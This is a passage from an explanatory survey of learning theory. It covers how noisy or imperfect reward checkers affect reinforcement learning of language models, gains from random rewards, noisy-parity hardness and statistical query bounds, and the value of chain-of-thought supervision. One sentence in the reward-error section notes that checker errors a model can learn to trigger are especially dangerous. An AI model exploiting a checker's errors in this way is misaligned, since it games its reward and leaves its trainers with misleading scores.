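The last column of this table gives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to identify one of the 2^1000 programs in the first section. Identifying one takes 1,000 bits, so the bound is 1,000 divided by the bits per label.

| Labels flipped | Bits per label, at most | Labels needed for averaging, relative to clean ones | Fewest labels that can identify one of 2^1000 rules |
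| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.6 | 1,900 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 6.3 | 8,400 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 25 | 34,000 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Low error rates therefore increase the number of labels needed only a little, but error rates near 50% increase it greatly. Labels with 10% random errors are a better buy than clean labels if they cost less than about half as much.

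This calculation changes when successes are rare, because false positives (wrong attempts that the checker accepts) can far outnumber correct attempts. With a pass rate of one in a thousand, a perfect checker's reward carries 0.0114 bits. If the checker rejects 10% of correct attempts but makes no other errors, the reward carries 0.0099 bits. If it instead accepts 10% of wrong attempts, only about 1% of the attempts it rewards are correct, and the reward carries 0.0033 bits.

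### Experiments with imperfect checkers

Real checkers make both kinds of error. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of training with automatic rewards. They find that programs that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, such as "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", while language models that act as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how such errors affect the standard method that compares each attempt with the average of its group. Everything depends on

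J = (share of correct attempts accepted) − (share of wrong attempts accepted).

If the errors are random, a correct attempt's expected reward exceeds a wrong attempt's by J. In the paper's theoretical model, accuracy climbs towards 100% if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and collapses if J is negative. As long as J stays positive, noise changes how fast accuracy climbs but not the level it approaches. When a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards, its performance switched from improving to deteriorating as J fell below zero.

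The prediction about where training ends up assumes that training can continue as long as necessary. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Rad and colleagues, clean rewards led to a score of 20.8%. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tried to undo the effect of the errors. They trained small language models on mathematics problems and tested them on six problem sets. During training, they accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones, so J was 0.7. Their "backward" correction subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides by J, so an accepted answer scores 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one scores −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. On average, a correct answer then scores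 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one scores 0.

The "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives accepted attempts a weight of 0.2 and rejected attempts −0.8. These weights average to zero for correct attempts and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong attempts less likely and correct ones relatively more likely. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards. Neither can add information, because each only rescales a reward the learner already had. Both must come after the step that compares attempts within a group, because that step cancels the rescaling.

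In a test with a real checker, Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate by sending some of the answers the checker had rejected to a small language model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score was 25.2% before training, 41.1% after training with the uncorrected checker, and 43.1% after training with the forward correction. Training with a language model as the only judge gave 29.6%.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain with the theory, because training made a model worse, whereas a weaker signal would only slow its progress. They made the false-negative rate depend on how an answer was formatted, 5% for some formats and 45% for others, with 20% false positives throughout. J was positive for every format, yet uncorrected training lowered the average score of a smaller Qwen model from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

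The most encouraging results come from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises, sampling a group of attempts at each one and sometimes reversing the results of the whole group. Training without reversals raised the model's average reward on separate exercises from 0.487 to 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the trained model's score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, though the confidence intervals are wide. At 20%, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

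By the averaging formula, 30% noise should require about six times as many labels. The small drop in performance suggests that clean training had far more rewards than it needed. Training with barely enough rewards would probably tolerate noise less well.

The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they occur together. If all the rewards in a group are flipped with probability η, the update for a flipped group reverses, so the average update is 1 − 2η times the clean one. When every attempt in a group is correct, flipping all the rewards changes nothing, because the attempts still score the same. Random errors in single attempts can give equally correct attempts different scores, and the model then learns from a difference that doesn't exist. With eight correct attempts and a 10% error rate, the chance that at least one is marked wrong is 57%. Plesner and colleagues found that errors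 in single attempts did more harm than group errors. At 10% noise, Qwen3 8B ended at 0.863 with single errors and 0.883 with group errors, and GLM4 9B ended at 0.835 and 0.895. Most of these comparisons used one or two runs.

Some models tolerate much less noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was 0.4.

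Some of the apparent tolerance to noisy labels arises because the labels were less noisy than researchers thought. Zhu and Kang (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) rechecked training data that earlier work had described as 100% wrong and found correct answers mixed in. Models trained on answers that really were wrong scored 8–10% lower on mathematics tests than models trained on clean data.

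Errors that recur every time don't average out, but they don't always do much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model with a deployed set of about three tests per exercise and compared it with one trained on about a hundred different tests per exercise. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new exercises the two models differed by only 0.20 points, probably because the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making without teaching it to make more. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that neither the error rate nor J predicts their effect well.

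### Why a few bits can be enough

The number of bits limits how many alternatives the feedback can distinguish, but not how much better one alternative is than another. Suppose a model writes out the steps for half of its arithmetic problems and gets 90% of them right, but answers the rest directly and gets only 30% right. Its pass rate is 60%. One bit is enough to specify the better method, and using that method on every problem would raise the pass rate to 90%.

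The main reply to the argument that reinforcement learning is hopelessly inefficient is that pretraining supplies a huge number of bits, but most of them have little to do with succeeding at any particular task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes this point by comparing rewards with demonstrations. A demonstration doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so the learner has to absorb the wording along with the method. With rewards, features that lead to success keep appearing in the better-scoring attempts, and the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many samples.

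The reply holds only if the model already has a good method to select. A model that had never seen language would need an enormous number of bits before any of its attempts succeeded.

If reinforcement learning transfers few bits, a small change to the model should be enough to store them. Engineers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the smallest standard version of LoRA matched full training when the team used reinforcement learning to teach Llama-3.1-8B mathematics. The team had expected this because their training set of about 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each, provides at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest version has about three million parameters. They chose Llama because the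 Qwen models' pretraining included data that improved their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

The result is consistent with the argument but is a weak test of it. At 16 bits each, the small version's three million parameters can hold 48 million bits, or 150 times the ceiling. The model could have learned many times more from reinforcement learning than the theory allows, and the small version might still have had room to store it.

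In a much tougher test, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adjusting just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. About 90,000 rewards on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, raised the model's score from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters on demonstrations raised it only to 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% with rewards and 84% with demonstrations.

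The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model's score as 88.2%, a figure from another team's evaluation, which would make the gain from 13 parameters less than four points. Some of the larger gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Across a wider set of six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full training raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

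Even so, a useful change that fits into 208 bits is good evidence that some improvements to a given starting model require very little information. Ord's ceilings can't by themselves predict how far reinforcement learning will go, because that also depends on how many bits separate the starting model from a good one, and nobody knows that number in advance for a new task.

### Improvement from random rewards

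In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried no information about whether its answers were right. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

This is consistent with the limit of zero bits, which applies to the information the rewards carry about the right answers. The model could already have had the knowledge it needed. Llama and OLMo2 (an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI) improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

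Shao and colleagues' explanation involves clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. A token with probability 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but it can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, so clipping favors whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and strengthening that habit could improve its answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is and does not use any information in the rewards.

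A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. When researchers showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces how training on uninformative rewards can switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

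Contamination explains the high scores on MATH-500 well, but other factors may also contribute. Gupta and Joshi also cite work that found gains outside the Qwen family and argued that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that the gains depend instead on the strength of the starting model. They consider the question open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the role of the starting model by training two versions of OLMo-2 on the same responses with the same random rewards. One version is from the end of pretraining, and the other had a further five billion tokens of training. The outcomes differ, and because the training data are identical, the difference must come from the models. When the prompts are random tokens with no hint of a task, the models improve little.

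A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the feedback was informative. Correct rewards raised Qwen's score by 29.1 points, but random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of that gain, so the full gain can't be attributed to the rewards being correct. A team can test whether its checker works by repeating the training with random rewards and comparing the results. Gupta and Joshi recommend this, along with testing more than one family of models on problems published after the models' training data were collected.

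## When is the answer in the data but too costly to compute?

Hidden parity is the standard example of a problem where the data contain the answer but nobody knows a fast way to extract it. Each example is a string of n random bits, labeled "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones in a hidden subset of its positions. The learner has to find the subset. This is easy if all the labels are correct, but it appears to be infeasible for large n if a fixed share of them are wrong, even though the data still determine the subset.

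### Parity with perfect labels

Each position has an unknown, which is 1 if the position belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it doesn't. A string's label is "odd" or "even" depending on the sum of the unknowns at the positions where the string has a 1. If 100 is labeled "even", the first position isn't in the subset, so if 101 is labeled "odd", the third position must be.

Every label is therefore a linear equation, and n independent equations determine n unknowns. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together until each contains a single unknown, solves them in about n³ steps. For 100 bits, that is about a million steps, and 110 random examples determine the subset with more than 99.9% probability.

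Elimination is fast, but it doesn't use the subset's size, so even here it needs somewhat more data than is needed to identify the subset. If the learner knows that exactly 20 of the 100 positions matter, there are about 5 × 10^20 possible subsets. Identifying the right one takes 69 bits of information, so about 69 labels could be enough. But 69 equations in 100 unknowns have at least two billion solutions, and the learner would have to search them for one with exactly 20 ones.

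### Why averages reveal so little

Gradient descent doesn't add equations together. It relies on averages over many examples, and for a hidden parity these averages contain almost no information.

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. They disagree when the positions that belong to only one of the two subsets contain an odd number of ones, which happens half the time if the bits are random. A guess with 19 of the 20 positions right is therefore 50% accurate, the same as a guess with all 20 wrong. As with the yes/no lock, the learner gets no sign that it is close. Unlike a failed try at the lock, each parity label carries up to a full bit of information, but averaging destroys most of it.

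Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model, which describes learners that see only averages, never individual examples. In the definition Blum, Kalai and Wasserman give in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, the learner chooses a property of labelled examples, such as "the first two bits are equal and the label is odd", and a tolerance τ. It receives the probability that a random example has this property, with an error of up to τ. With real data, averaging about 1/τ² examples would give an answer this accurate.

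The learner gains little from each answer, because the squares of a fixed statistic's correlations with all the parities add up to at most one. So at most 1/τ² parities can move the answer by more than the tolerance τ. For any other parity, the learner may get the same answer as if the labels were coin flips. At a tolerance of 0.001, each question rules out at most a million of the 5 × 10^20 subsets, so the learner could need more than 5 × 10^14 questions.

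The general theorem also covers learners that only need to do noticeably better than guessing. If a class contains d nearly uncorrelated rules, such a learner must ask at least d^(1/3)/2 questions or use a tolerance below 2/d^(1/3). For the 5 × 10^20 subsets, that means four million questions or a tolerance of one in four million, and meeting that tolerance would take about 16 trillion examples per question. If the subset can have any size, d is 2^n, so the number of questions or the precision required grows exponentially with n. This bound relies on no unproved assumption and holds however much the learner computes between questions.

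### What wrong labels do to elimination

Now suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong at random. Each label carries at most 0.53 bits, so finding 20 relevant positions out of 100 takes at least 69/0.53, or about 130 labels. Searching all the subsets wouldn't require many more. With 200 labels, the right subset would match about 180 of them, and probably no wrong subset would match more than about 165. But at a billion subsets a second, the search would take 17,000 years.

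Elimination fails because adding equations also combines their errors. Blum and colleagues show that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2.

If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the sum of two labels modulo 2 is right 82% of the time, the sum of ten 55%, and the sum of 50 only 50.0007%. Gaussian elimination on 100 unknown bits typically adds together about 50 equations to isolate each bit, so its answer for each bit is barely better than a coin flip.

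Their own method uses very many examples to keep the sums short. For 100 bits, the learner could divide each string into five blocks of 20 and draw about five million examples. A block has about a million possible patterns, so many examples share the same last block, and adding two of these gives a string whose last block is all zeros. The learer picks one example from each group that shares a last block, adds it to the others in the group, and then repeats this for the fourth, third and second blocks. About a million strings remain, each the sum of 16 originals, with 1s only in the first block. There is a good chance that one of them has a 1 only in the first position, and its label is then the unknown for that position.

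That label is right 51.4% of the time, so a majority vote over several thousand repetitions, each with fresh examples, would determine the unknown. The method therefore uses tens of billions of examples, although a couple of hundred contain the answer. In general, both the running time and the number of examples are 2^O(n/log n), where O(n/log n) means at most a constant times n/log n. The running time is only slightly better than the 2^n of an exhaustive search, but this is the best known general method for a constant error rate.

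However, counting subsets can make a problem look harder than it is. A learner can solve the 100-bit problem much faster by collecting a few thousand labels, picking 100 at random, solving the equations as if there were no errors, and checking the solution on the rest. All 100 labels are right about once in 38,000 tries. Some batches don't determine a unique solution, so it takes about 130,000 tries, which a laptop could complete in under a minute. With 1,000 bits, the chance of picking 1,000 correct labels falls to about one in 6 × 10^45. Computational hardness is a claim about how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem, so it may not apply at a particular size.

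### Which kinds of training the bound describes

Each component of a gradient is an average over examples, so training on large batches fits the statistical query model well. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) reports earlier work showing that a network's gradient is essentially the same no matter which parity function produced the labels.

The paper adds that this doesn't prove gradient methods fail, because a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients computed on individual inputs.

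Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, show that the size of the batch matters a great deal. They compare stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time with gradient descent on large batches, and prove that the error rate of the second method is at least

1/2 − (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here m is the batch size, σ is the amount of noise in the gradients, and C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets. J adds up the sizes of the gradients when the same network trains on random labels, so it doesn't depend on the target. For subsets of 20 positions out of 100, C is about 2 × 10^−21. As the batch grows, the bracketed term shrinks towards C and the error rate approaches that of guessing, whatever the network's architecture or starting parameters.

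When m is 1, the bracket is at least 1 and the bound no longer implies that the error is close to one half. Abbe and Sandon prove that learning can in fact succeed in this case. The gradient on a single example can reveal the whole example, so a network with suitable starting parameters can store examples in its parameters and then carry out the steps of any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. This works even if the gradients contain a little noise.

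The second theorem has little bearing on ordinary training, because its starting parameters have to encode the algorithm that the network will run, and engineers normally start from random parameters. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from a random start fails, even on one example at a time, if the target is nearly uncorrelated with what random networks compute. So the statistical query bound is proven for large batches with imprecise gradients, and is at most a good guide to small batches from a random start.

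### How networks learn small parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary training could learn parities of two, three or four positions out of 10, 20 or 30. The experiments used 15 network configurations, batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples, and several learning rates and distributions of random starting weights. For every combination of problem, network, batch size and starting distribution, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, also succeeded but needed batches of at least 16.

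These problems are small enough for a computer to try every subset in a moment. There are 27,405 ways to choose four positions out of 30, so about 15 labels are enough to identify the right four. The number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, where n is the total number of positions and k is the number of relevant ones. This is close to the limit for statistical query learners. On larger problems the growth became steeper.

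In most runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then suddenly fell to zero. Despite the sudden drop, the network does not seem to have been guessing at random until it got lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million trials did. Its speed would also increase in proportion to the network's width, but the benefit of extra width soon levelled off.

Barak and colleagues explain the mechanism with a single artificial neuron that switches on when most of its inputs are positive. The gradient for a relevant position depends on how well this majority rule correlates with a parity of the other k − 1 relevant positions. For an irrelevant position, it depends on the correlation with a parity of k + 1 positions. Majority correlates slightly more strongly with the smaller parity, so the parameters for the relevant positions move a little faster. The difference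 between the gradients is about n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. Ignoring constants, that is 2,500 examples when three of 50 positions are relevant and 10^38 when 20 of 100 are.

A flat error curve therefore doesn't show whether the network is slowly strengthening the right parameters or learning nothing. Barak and colleagues could distinguish the two by measuring how far the parameters had moved from their starting values. This distance increased steadily long before the error fell.

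The difficulty also depends on what the labels contain. If each label included the running parity after every relevant position as well as the final answer, the learner could find the positions one at a time.

### Labels that depend on a few directions

Real tasks rarely involve random bits, so theorists also study a smoother family of problems called multi-index models. Each example has d measurements, but the label depends only on a few weighted sums of them, or "directions". A model with one direction is called a single-index model. The family includes small neural networks and a version of parity in which the label is the sign of the product of r weighted sums. For a fixed number of directions, a learner with unlimited computing power needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

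In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) work out how many examples a fast learner needs when the measurements follow a normal distribution. The number depends on an exponent k*, which is defined through a series of "leaps". The size of the first leap is the lowest degree of any polynomial of the hidden sums that correlates with some function of the label. Once the learner has found some of the sums, it can use them together with the label to find others, and k* is the largest leap it has to make. They give an algorithm that needs about d^(k*/2) examples, or d if k* is below 2, and prove that methods based on low-degree polynomials can't succeed with substantially fewer.

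| Target | Largest leap | Examples for a fast learner when d = 1,000, ignoring constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polynomial, or a network of rectified linear units | At most 2 | 1,000 |
| Sign of a product of 4 sums | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| Sign of a product of 6 sums | 6 | 1,000,000,000 |

Most targets are easy by this measure. Damian and colleagues prove that replacing the hidden sums with almost any random mixture of them lowers k* to 2 or less. Parity is hard because its parts cancel perfectly, and a small change to the target usually breaks the cancellation. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) makes a similar claim for trained networks.

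These results are encouraging, but they ignore constants that may be very large. Damian and colleagues describe a target that has a small exponent, but they expect the number of examples any fast learner needs to grow exponentially with r. A learner can quickly find from the labels which r − 1 dimensions matter, but searching for the individual directions within them is hard.

Noise can also make ordinary targets hard to learn. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, study single-index models in which the target depends on the size of a weighted sum of the measurements but not on its sign. When the signal-to-noise ratio λ is small, a learner with unlimited computing needs about 1/λ examples per measurement. The best algorithm in a broad class of iterative methods needs about 1/λ^β, where β depends on the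 target function. β is 1 for the square function, so there is no large gap, but it is 2 for many other functions. With λ = 0.01 and β = 2, the unlimited learner needs about 100 examples per measurement and the iterative algorithm about 10,000.

The same gap can appear without noisy labels. In a network whose output is the sum of p similar units, when a learner tries to identify one unit, the others act as noise. For functions with the same symmetry, a learner needs about p examples per measurement with unlimited computing and about p^β with the fast algorithm. These results assume normally distributed measurements and hold in the limit of very large problems. Defilippis and colleagues expect them to extend to other data but haven't proved it.

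### What the evidence for hardness is worth

Nobody has proved that noisy parity, or any similar learning problem, is hard for every algorithm. Theorists rely on three kinds of evidence instead.

A reduction shows that a fast algorithm for one problem would also solve another problem that people believe to be hard. That second problem is often noisy parity. For example, Barak and colleagues cite a proof that uses noisy parity to show that finding the best threshold rule for arbitrary noisy data is hard. A threshold rule compares a weighted sum with a cutoff. With three bits, the threshold rule "at least two bits are ones" matches the parity rule "the number of ones is even" on six of the eight possible strings. An algorithm that always found a nearly optimal threshold rule would therefore predict this parity better than chance, and the bits it needed to do so would be the ones the parity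 depends on. Larger parities have similar but weaker correlations with threshold rules.

A reduction shows that a problem is hard only if the assumption behind it is true. Michael Alekhnovich conjectured in 2003 that noisy parity is hard, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this, so people have a strong incentive to look for a fast method. Even if the conjecture is true, the reduction proves hardness only for data that contain a disguised parity. A company fitting a threshold rule to its sales figures may not have this difficulty.

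Theorists can also prove, without any assumption, that a restricted family of algorithms fails. The statistical query bound is one such result, but it doesn't rule out algorithms outside that family. Gaussian elimination, for example, learns parities in polynomial time when the labels are noiseless. Even with noisy labels, the method of Blum and colleagues runs in polynomial time if the parity depends only on the first log n × log log n positions, while statistical query learners still fail.

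Low-degree polynomials are another restricted family. For example, the number of triangles in a network is a polynomial of degree 3. Wein explains that such methods provably fail to find a planted group of acquaintances much smaller than √n, and that they tend to capture the best known algorithms for problems of this kind. This success led to the low-degree conjecture, which is roughly that no fast algorithm can distinguish structured data from pure noise if polynomials of degree slightly above log n can't, as long as the data are symmetric and contain some random noise.

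*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026), a preprint from July, gives a counterexample to that conjecture. It constructs random networks with a hidden algebraic structure in which every small set of connections looks exactly like coin flips, so low-degree polynomials can't detect the structure. But a fast test can distinguish these networks from truly random ones. The test takes a small part of the network's table of connections, multiplies entries together in a particular way, and uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the resulting columns are independent. The columns are almost always independent in a random network but not in the structured one. This holds even if a small fixed share of the structured network's connections are random, because enough columns are unaffected by the noise to reveal the dependence. The test takes about n² steps, proportional to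 the size of the input.

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) had already refuted a related version of the conjecture, but with a slower test. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) describes a failure of the method in a more natural statistical problem, though that problem doesn't satisfy all the conditions of the original conjecture. These results don't make the planted group easy to find, and the lower bound of Damian and colleagues remains a valid theorem about polynomials. But we now need a further condition to infer that every fast algorithm fails when low-degree polynomials fail, and nobody has identified that condition.

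Finally, the failure of known methods is meaningful evidence when many capable people have tried to do better. Decades of work on the planted group haven't produced a polynomial-time algorithm that gets below the order of √n. The same evidence is weak for a new problem that few have studied. Researchers can also mistake a limit of one training procedure for a limit on learning. Defilippis and colleagues describe an earlier exponent that seemed to determine how many examples gradient methods need for a single-index model. Later methods needed fewer examples than it implied because they used each example more than once or changed the measure of error.

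A long record of failed attempts and the bound on statistical queries both support the view that noisy parity is computationally hard, and its hardness is a standard assumption in reductions. For most practical training tasks, the only evidence of hardness is a few failed attempts. Failure to train on such a task is therefore a reason to suspect a computational limit but doesn't establish one.

### Better labels also reduce the computation

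More accurate labels can make a problem computationally easier as well as reducing the number of examples it requires. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *More Supervision, Less Computation*, prove this for a learner that must detect whether two groups differ. Suppose that researchers take d measurements from each of n patients, some healthy and some ill, and that at most s of the measurements have different averages in the two groups. Each patient's label is right with probability (1 + α)/2, so α = 1 means perfect labels and α = 0 means coin flips. (One passage in the paper reverses the two, but its formula and results follow this definition.)

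The strength of the signal, γ, is the sum of the squared differences between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, if the measurements are independent. Ignoring constants, a learner with unlimited computing can detect a difference if γ is at least

min(√(s log d / n), s log d / (α²n)),

and a fast learner can detect it if γ is at least

min(√(s²/n), s log d / (α²n)).

The second term is the same in both formulas. It comes from a fast method that uses the labels to compare the two labelled groups on one measurement at a time. The α² is the usual penalty for comparing averages with flipped labels, since α = 1 − 2η.

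The first term comes from ignoring the labels. If the groups differ, the patients as a whole vary more than usual along some combination of s measurements. A learner with unlimited computing power can check every such combination. A fast algorithm can instead check whether each measurement on its own varies more than usual, but this needs a stronger signal.

Take s = 100, n = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000. There are then about 10^442 combinations to check.

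| α | Labels that are wrong | Weakest detectable signal, unlimited computing | Weakest detectable signal, fast learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.37 | 1.00 |

With perfect labels, the fast method is as good as any, and in this example that remains true until about 20% of the labels are wrong. Between 20% and 31%, a method with unlimited computing power does best by ignoring the labels, but a fast method still does better as the labels become more accurate. Above 31%, the labels help neither method.

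To detect a signal of 0.37 when 35% of labels are wrong, a fast learner needs about 41,000 patients and one with unlimited computation needs about 10,000. Reducing the errors to 25% lowers the fast learner's requirement to about 15,000 but leaves the unlimited learner's unchanged. With perfect labels, both need about 3,700.

These figures show the pattern but aren't usable as estimates. With its constants included, the theorem for unlimited computing requires at least 65,000 patients for this s and d. The limit for fast learners is proved without relying on a conjecture, but only for an extended version of the statistical query model, so a fast method outside that model might do better.

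## Do worked solutions make hard tasks learnable?

A worked solution is a longer label that can be more informative than an answer alone, because it includes the steps that lead to the answer. For some problems that appear infeasible to learn from answers alone, these steps make learning fast. They can also greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs, although for some problems they hardly reduce it.

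### One rule applied many times

A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. Joshi and colleagues turn this process into a learning problem. A next-token generator is a rule f that reads a string and returns one token. It answers a prompt in T steps, and each token it returns is added to the end of the string before the next step. The last token is the answer, and the tokens before it are the chain of thought. Every step uses the same rule, so the learner has only one rule to find, however long the chain is.

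Suppose f reads the last two bits and returns 1 only if both are 0. From the prompt 00 it writes 1, 0, 0, 1, so if T is 4, the answer is 1. Under end-to-end supervision, the learner sees only the prompt and the answer. Under chain-of-thought supervision, it also sees the three bits in between. In both cases, the learner is tested on how often it gives the right final answer to a new prompt.

This f is a linear threshold rule, which means it can be computed by comparing a weighted sum of its input bits with a cutoff. There are 14 such rules on two bits. Four of them give the answer 1 from this prompt, but only one produces the whole chain 1, 0, 0, 1.

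### How many examples the steps save

The bound for finite classes doesn't depend on T, even if the learner sees only final answers. But many classes are infinite, or so large that this bound is useless. Theorists then use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in a class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The number of examples a learner needs to reach an error of ε is roughly the VC dimension divided by ε.

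An invented example shows why the length of the chain can matter. Suppose f first writes out a secret table of 1,000 bits, the same for every prompt, and then gives the entry whose number is in the prompt. If the text so far doesn't match its table, f returns 0. The class of all such rules, one for each table, has a VC dimension of only 1. But a learner that sees only final answers gets one table entry per example. With random prompts, it has seen about 39% of the entries after 500 examples, and it needs about 2,300 examples to see 90%. A learner that sees the steps can read the whole table from the first example.

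Joshi and colleagues prove that end-to-end learning needs at most about T times as many examples as the VC dimension of f's class would suggest, and that it sometimes needs that many. For any D and any length T, they construct a class of VC dimension D in which every learner given fewer than DT/2 final answers will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time on some target.

The proof of the upper bound counts the strings that f could have read. If the steps are hidden, one prompt could have led to about 2^T different strings, and the learner has to account for how f behaves on all of them. If the steps are visible, f read only T strings. The bound on the number of examples grows with the logarithm of this count, so it grows with T when the steps are hidden and with log T when they are visible.

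In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) show that the number of examples needed for end-to-end learning can grow at almost any rate between no dependence on T and proportional growth. For every rate r(T) that never decreases and satisfies r(T₁ + T₂) ≤ r(T₁) + r(T₂), such as √T, there is a class whose number of required examples grows at that rate. They also prove that no single measure of a class similar to the VC dimension can both determine whether its growth is slower than proportional and bound that growth.

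Hanneke and colleagues remove the dependence on T entirely when the steps are shown, but their bound includes a constant that can be exponentially large in the VC dimension. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) removes that constant for binary tokens. Its method trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and lets them vote on each token. At 99% confidence, it needs 18 predictors for chains of 1,000 tokens and 28 for chains of a million. Voting helps because different predictors can fail at different steps, as long as most are right at each one. A single predictor must be right at every step, and even one that fits all the training chains can need a number of examples that grows with log T.

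| | Final answers only | Steps shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the learner sees | The prompt and the last token | The prompt and all T tokens |
| Examples needed if f's class has VC dimension D | Up to about DT/ε, depending on the class | At most about D/ε |
| Examples that suffice for linear thresholds on d bits | About d²/ε | About d/ε |
| Computing time for linear thresholds | Believed to be more than polynomial | Polynomial |

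(The table leaves out constants and logarithms.)

### Fast learning from steps, hard learning from answers

The larger benefit for linear thresholds is in computation. Suppose f is a linear threshold rule that reads the last d bits of the string, its "window". The weights can be any real numbers, but there are only finitely many different rules, at most about 2^10,300 for a window of 100 bits. The bound for finite classes then implies that about 290,000 final answers are enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence, however long the chain is.

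If the learner sees the steps, it can find a suitable rule quickly, because each token gives a linear inequality. In the two-bit example, let w₁ and w₂ be the weights and c the cutoff. The step from 00 to 1 means 0 ≥ c, the step from 01 to 0 means w₂ < c, and the step from 10 to 0 means w₁ < c. Adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ < 2c, and 2c ≤ c because c ≤ 0, so f must return 0 on 11 even though that input never occurred. Linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities in polynomial time. The same approach works for any class where it is easy to fit a rule to pairs of a string and its next token.

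If the steps are hidden, the bits f read after the first step are unknown, because they depend on the weights the learner is trying to find, so the conditions are no longer linear. Joshi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time learner can guarantee even a 49% error rate from final answers, provided that small circuits made of a few layers of threshold rules are hard to learn. This assumption follows from several standard ones in cryptography, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption.

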